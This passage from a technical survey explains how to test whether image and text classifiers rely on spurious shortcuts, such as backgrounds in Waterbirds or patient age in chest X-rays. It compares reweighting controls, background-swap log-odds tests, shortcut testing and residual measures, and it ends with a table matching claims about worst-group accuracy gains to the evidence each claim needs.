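| Association-only weights | $P(y)P(a)/P(y,a)$ | 14.7 | 0 | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| Group balancing | $1/(4P(y,a))$ | 21.4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Kamiran and Calders described the association-only weights, which are the same as Schrouff and colleagues' joint balancing, as a way to remove discrimination from training data. The group-balancing weight is the product of the association-only, class-balancing and attribute-balancing weights. For a waterbird on land, this is 14.7 × 2.2 × 0.67, or about 21.4. Comparing association-only weights with group balancing therefore shows how much the class and attribute proportions matter once the correlation is removed.

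We can calculate the accuracy to expect under each control. Suppose the classifier knows the background exactly, and the evidence from the bird is normally distributed within each class, with a mean 1.5 standard deviations from the midpoint between the classes. If the classifier always picks the more probable label in the weighted data, its accuracies are as follows.

| Control | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Waterbirds on water | Class effect | Interaction |
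|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 99.8% | 82.0% | 54.8% | 98.1% | 14.4 | 30.5 |
| Class balancing | 99.3% | 69.8% | 69.9% | 99.3% | 0.0 | 29.5 |
| Attribute balancing | 99.8% | 82.0% | 54.8% | 98.1% | 14.4 | 30.5 |
| Association-only weights | 97.1% | 97.1% | 86.5% | 86.5% | 10.6 | 0.0 |
| Group balancing | 93.3% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Class balancing raises WGA by 15 points here but barely changes the interaction. A developer who looked only at WGA could wrongly conclude that balancing had reduced the model's reliance on the shortcut.

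The calculation describes an ideal classifier with unlimited data. Real networks gained much less from class balancing on Waterbirds. Yang and colleagues measured a gain of about 3 points at most. Attribute balancing does not help the ideal classifier, and it may help a real network only a little even if rarity is the problem, because reweighting the existing images adds no new ones. A better test for rarity is to enlarge the whole training set in the same proportions and see whether accuracy on the rare background rises for both classes.

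Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) used class balancing as a control in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*. They studied coresets, small subsets that stand in for a full training set, on ten datasets with known spurious correlations. To separate the effect of the correlation from that of class imbalance, which some selection methods create, they drew equal proportions from each class as far as the data allowed. They also gave every coreset the same number of training steps, since a network trained on less data would otherwise get fewer updates.

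One measure of a group's bias is $P(a\mid y)/P(a)$, the reciprocal of its association-only weight. Its largest value in the Waterbirds training set is 3.7, for waterbirds on water. Balancing the classes lowers this maximum to 1.9, even though 95% of each class still appears on its usual background. The measure is therefore comparable only between sets with the same class proportions, which is another reason for the control. Some selection methods produced less biased coresets by favouring difficult examples, but this did not reliably raise WGA, so a change in the training data is weak evidence of a change in the model.

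The developer has to tune every control equally carefully, as in any comparison against ERM. In 2019 experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, ERM's WGA on Waterbirds fell from 60.0% to 21.3% with a strong penalty on large weights, and to 6.7% when they stopped training after one pass through the data.

Group balancing is also not an upper limit on what a correction can achieve. In another comparison, Sagawa and colleagues tuned three methods over the same range of settings and obtained these worst-group accuracies:

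| Dataset | ERM | Sampling all groups equally | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

On MultiNLI, equal sampling did slightly worse than ERM, but group DRO gained 11 points. A developer who stopped at equal sampling would have concluded that the groups did not matter. The differences between equal sampling and group DRO on Waterbirds and CelebA are less certain because the standard errors are 1 to 3 points.

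Part of a gain can also come from correcting for small groups. With group DRO and a strong penalty, the difference between training and test accuracy on Waterbirds was 15.4 points for the smallest group but only 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant they tuned. This makes training focus on groups that the network is likely to overfit. WGA rose from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds, but only from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. The adjustment depends on group size, not on which groups are aligned.

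### Changing only the attribute

The interaction can shrink even when a model relies on the attribute as much as before. Suppose the bird moves a model's score 1.5 standard deviations towards the right label, and the background moves it 0.75 towards or away from that label. Accuracy is then 98.8% on aligned groups and 77.3% on conflicting ones. If better features raise the bird's contribution to 2.5, the accuracies become 99.9% and 96.0%. WGA rises by 18.7 points and the interaction shrinks from 21.4 points to 3.9, although the background still moves the score by 0.75.

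A background swap measures this influence directly. Waterbirds suits the test because its source photographs come with masks that mark the pixels of each bird:

1. Cut each test bird out and paste it onto several land backgrounds and several water backgrounds.
2. Record the predicted probability of "waterbird" each time.
3. Compare land with water, both in the predicted probability and in how often the predicted label changes.
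4. Compare two backgrounds of the same type, such as two forests, to see how much any new background changes the prediction.

The predicted probability can reveal reliance that the label conceals. If a model gives "waterbird" a probability of 95% on water and 70% on land, the label stays the same, but the odds drop from 19 to 1 to about 2.3 to 1. Odds are also more informative when the model is very confident. A drop from 99.9% to 99% looks small, yet it divides the odds by 10. A useful measure for $n$ birds is therefore the average change in the log-odds,

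$$R=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\log\frac{p_i^{\text{water}}}{1-p_i^{\text{water}}}-\log\frac{p_i^{\text{land}}}{1-p_i^{\text{land}}}\right|,$$

where $p_i^{\text{water}}$ and $p_i^{\text{land}}$ are the predicted probabilities of "waterbird" for bird $i$ on the two backgrounds.

Swapping the background can also reveal reliance on it that cancels out in the group accuracies. Suppose every test bird appears on both backgrounds and both classes count equally. If the model gets a share $u$ of the birds right only on the matching background and a share $v$ right only on the conflicting one, the interaction is $u-v$, but the predicted label changes for a share $u+v$. If $u$ and $v$ are both 10%, the interaction is zero, but the prediction changes for 20% of the birds.

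Similar edits work for other attributes, such as the watermark that Li and colleagues added to ImageNet photographs. Bell and colleagues' statistic $K$ also compares predicted probabilities, but it compares two networks on the same images, so it does not isolate the attribute's effect.

Swapping an attribute by editing the image may change more than that attribute. Pasting leaves visible edges, and a bird lit by the sun over open water may look odd in a forest. The same-type swap reveals some of these problems, but not those that occur only when the background type changes. For attributes such as sex, an editing tool may also alter hair or clothing.

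*UNMASK* (2026), which looks for shortcuts in text classifiers, starts with a simpler test that doesn't require editing the texts. It takes examples that contain a suspect cue but don't have the label associated with it, and measures how often the classifier predicts that label anyway. It then compares this rate with the rate when the cue is absent, and runs tests with altered texts only for cues that show a significant difference.

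Le and colleagues' results allow a similar comparison on Waterbirds. With ERM, the network labelled 13.5% of landbirds on water as waterbirds, compared with 0.4% of landbirds on land. After DFR, the figures were 8.7% and 4.4%, so the difference fell from 13.1 to 4.2 points. But examples with and without the cue may differ in other ways, so this comparison can only suggest that the network relies on the cue. *UNMASK* also makes the comparison on training data, where a network that has memorised every label would show no difference.

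The altered images that Hackstein and Bender use for counterfactual knowledge distillation also provide a test that does not require a named attribute. They call an altered image a false counterfactual if an irrelevant change reversed the prediction. Such images can reveal reliance on shortcuts that nobody had thought of. However, the result depends on which changes the image generator can make and on someone judging them correctly.

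### Shortcut testing

Nobody can change a patient's age in a chest X-ray and keep everything else the same. Age may also be useful for a diagnosis, so not all reliance on it is a mistake. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, therefore call the use of an attribute a shortcut only if it affects fairness without considerably improving performance. Their test varies how strongly a network encodes the attribute:

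1. Train a network to make the diagnosis and predict age from the same features. Strengthen, weaken or reverse the influence of the age task on the features, using 25 settings and five training runs for each.
2. Freeze the features of each of the 125 models and fit a linear model that predicts age from them. A larger error means that the features contain less information about age.
3. Measure unfairness by how quickly the rates of true and false positives change with age.
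4. Calculate the rank correlation between the age error and the unfairness. A significant negative correlation indicates a shortcut, because models that encode age less are then fairer.

The method was tested on the NIH chest X-rays, where the diagnosis was effusion (fluid around the lungs), and on photographs of skin conditions. Removing some of the X-rays also created one training set with a larger age difference between the classes and another with almost none.

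| Diagnosis and training set | Age difference between classes | Rank correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original | 3.1 years | −0.22 | 0.016 |
| Effusion, larger age difference | 11.2 years | −0.67 | below 0.001 |
| Effusion, balanced ages | almost none | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Acne, original | 18.6 years | −0.18 | 0.075 |

Balancing the ages removed the sign of a shortcut, and the average AUROC stayed at 88%. In CheXpert, the test also found a shortcut based on patients' race when the diagnosis was an enlarged heart, and some of the models were fairer than the original without performing worse.

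Information about age in the features did not by itself predict unfairness. Brown and colleagues compared X-ray models whose features predicted age with an error between 8.5 and 9.5 years. Performance differed by 1.6% per decade of age with balanced ages and by 47% with the larger age difference. This matters for last-layer retraining, which can leave an attribute in the features without the model using it.

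The acne result shows that a gap between groups can exist without evidence of a shortcut. The model encoded age strongly and was much less sensitive to acne in older patients, yet weakening the encoding did not consistently make the model fairer. Brown and colleagues suggest that acne may look different in older patients or that its labels may be less reliable. But the correlation between age encoding and fairness was −0.18, close to the −0.22 that they count as evidence of a shortcut for effusion, so the test did not rule out a weak shortcut for acne.

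The test also detects only whether a shortcut is present in a training setup. It does not measure the shortcut's size or assess a particular model. It requires training settings that produce wide variation in how strongly models encode age, and enough patients in every age range to measure fairness reliably. Brown and colleagues advise against measures, such as worst-group performance, that can mainly reflect changes in overall performance. Weakening the encoding of age can make diagnosis worse for everyone, which would lower worst-group accuracy even if the model became fairer.

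### Higher scores with reliance left

Several studies have found that models still relied on an attribute after a correction had raised WGA. Le and colleagues checked for this in 2023 with class activation maps, which highlight the parts of an image that contribute most to a prediction. On skin images with a patch, DFR shifted the highlighting towards the lesion. In some images the patch no longer stood out, but in others the network still responded to it, though less than to the lesion.

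They traced this to individual features. Some responded to patches or other irrelevant areas, and DFR had given these a weight of zero. Others responded only to the lesion. But some of the features that DFR kept responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. A final layer that uses such a feature to detect the lesion also uses the patch, unless other features cancel the patch's contribution. DFR had set 96% of the weights to zero on ISIC and 65% on Waterbirds, so removing many features does not guarantee that the shortcut is removed.

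The maps are only suggestive. Le and colleagues show a few selected images, warn that activation maps may be inaccurate, and do not claim that the result extends to other datasets. Their group accuracies give some independent support. After DFR, accuracy was higher on images with a patch than on those without, by 18.1 points for benign images and 12.8 points for malignant ones. If the network had simply treated a patch as a sign of "benign", accuracy would have been lower on malignant images with a patch. Perhaps it learned to tell the added patches from the original ones, since the refitting data contained added patches only on malignant images.

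Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, measured the shortcut's remaining influence directly. They kept the bird or car fixed, removed or replaced the shortcut, and compared the predicted probabilities. Their residual is the distance between the corrected prediction and the prediction without the shortcut, divided by the same distance before correction. A residual of 0 means the correction removed all of the influence, and 1 means it removed none. They averaged the results over two kinds of network.

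| Method | Waterbirds, WGA | Waterbirds, residual | UrbanCars, WGA | UrbanCars, residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 75.8% | 0.89 | 47.7% | 0.92 |
| JTT | 88.2% | 0.68 | 65.0% | 0.74 |
| Group DRO | 91.0% | 0.64 | 68.9% | 0.70 |
| DFR | 89.8% | 0.61 | 66.2% | 0.68 |
| Shortcut removed from the image | 85.7% | 0.36 | 63.8% | 0.41 |
| Evidence Reset | 93.8% | 0.14 | 77.3% | 0.17 |

On Waterbirds, DFR removed 58% of ERM's worst-group errors but lowered the residual by only 31%. The two measures also rank methods differently. Removing the background left it with much less influence than DFR or group DRO did, but gave a lower WGA, probably because the edited images were unfamiliar to the network.

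There are two reasons to be cautious about the exact residuals. An uncorrected network should have a residual of 1 by definition, but ERM has 0.89 and 0.92, so the calculation for the existing methods must differ in some way. Evidence Reset is also Wang and Lu's own method, and its training explicitly rewards predictions close to those without the shortcut, which favours it on this measure.

Evidence Reset replaces the network's internal values at the shortcut's position with an estimate of what they would be without the shortcut. Wang and Lu found that such replacements stopped working beyond about 60% of the network's depth, because information about the shortcut had spread to other positions. They conclude that a late correction may change the final output without removing the network's dependence on the shortcut. A late correction may still work if the final layer can separate the shortcut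 information from the core features, because it can then ignore that information wherever it is.

Concept-based corrections have a similar weakness. P-ClArC, for example, removes only one direction from the features. Suppose changing the background moves the features by $\delta$, and the angle between $\delta$ and the removed direction is $\theta$. A shift of length $\lVert\delta\rVert\sin\theta$ remains, so if the estimated direction is off by 30 degrees, the final layer can still use half of the shift. The direction of the shift may also vary between images, and then removing one direction cannot eliminate it completely. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a framework for detecting shortcuts in medical images, also notes that bias directions may persist after such a projection.

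Delzer and Bender's 2026 results are consistent with incomplete removal of the shortcut. On their symmetric datasets, worst-group accuracy was still 31 points below the average across groups after P-ClArC, and 23 points below it after RR-ClArC, which uses a training penalty instead. Group accuracies alone cannot show whether the remaining gap comes from the shortcut or from groups with very few images.

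In language models, too, accuracy can stay almost the same while reliance changes considerably. *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight* (2026) gave models example patients from which to learn a ranking rule, and measured their reliance on a field linked to a patient's group. Two conditions had similar error rates, 27.3% and 25.8%, but reliance was +10.1 points in the first and −8.1 points in the second. In another condition, reliance differed by 16.7 points between models whose accuracies differed by only about two points. These are average accuracies rather than WGA.

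### Matching the evidence to the claim

A developer who reports a gain can make several different claims about it, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Correcting the class proportions raised WGA | Class balancing alone gives most of the gain, and the class effect shrinks |
| More examples of a rare attribute value raised WGA | Accuracy on that value rises for every class when the training set grows in the same proportions, on average over several training samples |
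| Removing the correlation from the training data raised WGA | Association-only weights give most of the gain and shrink the interaction, with equally careful tuning of every control |
| The model handles missing combinations better | Accuracy rises on pairings that are absent from the training data, the validation data and any data for refitting |
| The model relies less on the attribute | Changing only the attribute moves the log-odds less than it did before the correction |
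| The model no longer relies on the attribute | Changing the attribute moves the log-odds no more than a same-type change does, for every class and for unclear images too, with enough images to detect a small effect |
| A shortcut causes a performance gap between patients | The gap shrinks consistently as many trained models encode the attribute less strongly |
| The features no longer contain the attribute | New classifiers, including non-linear ones, cannot predict the attribute from the features better than chance |
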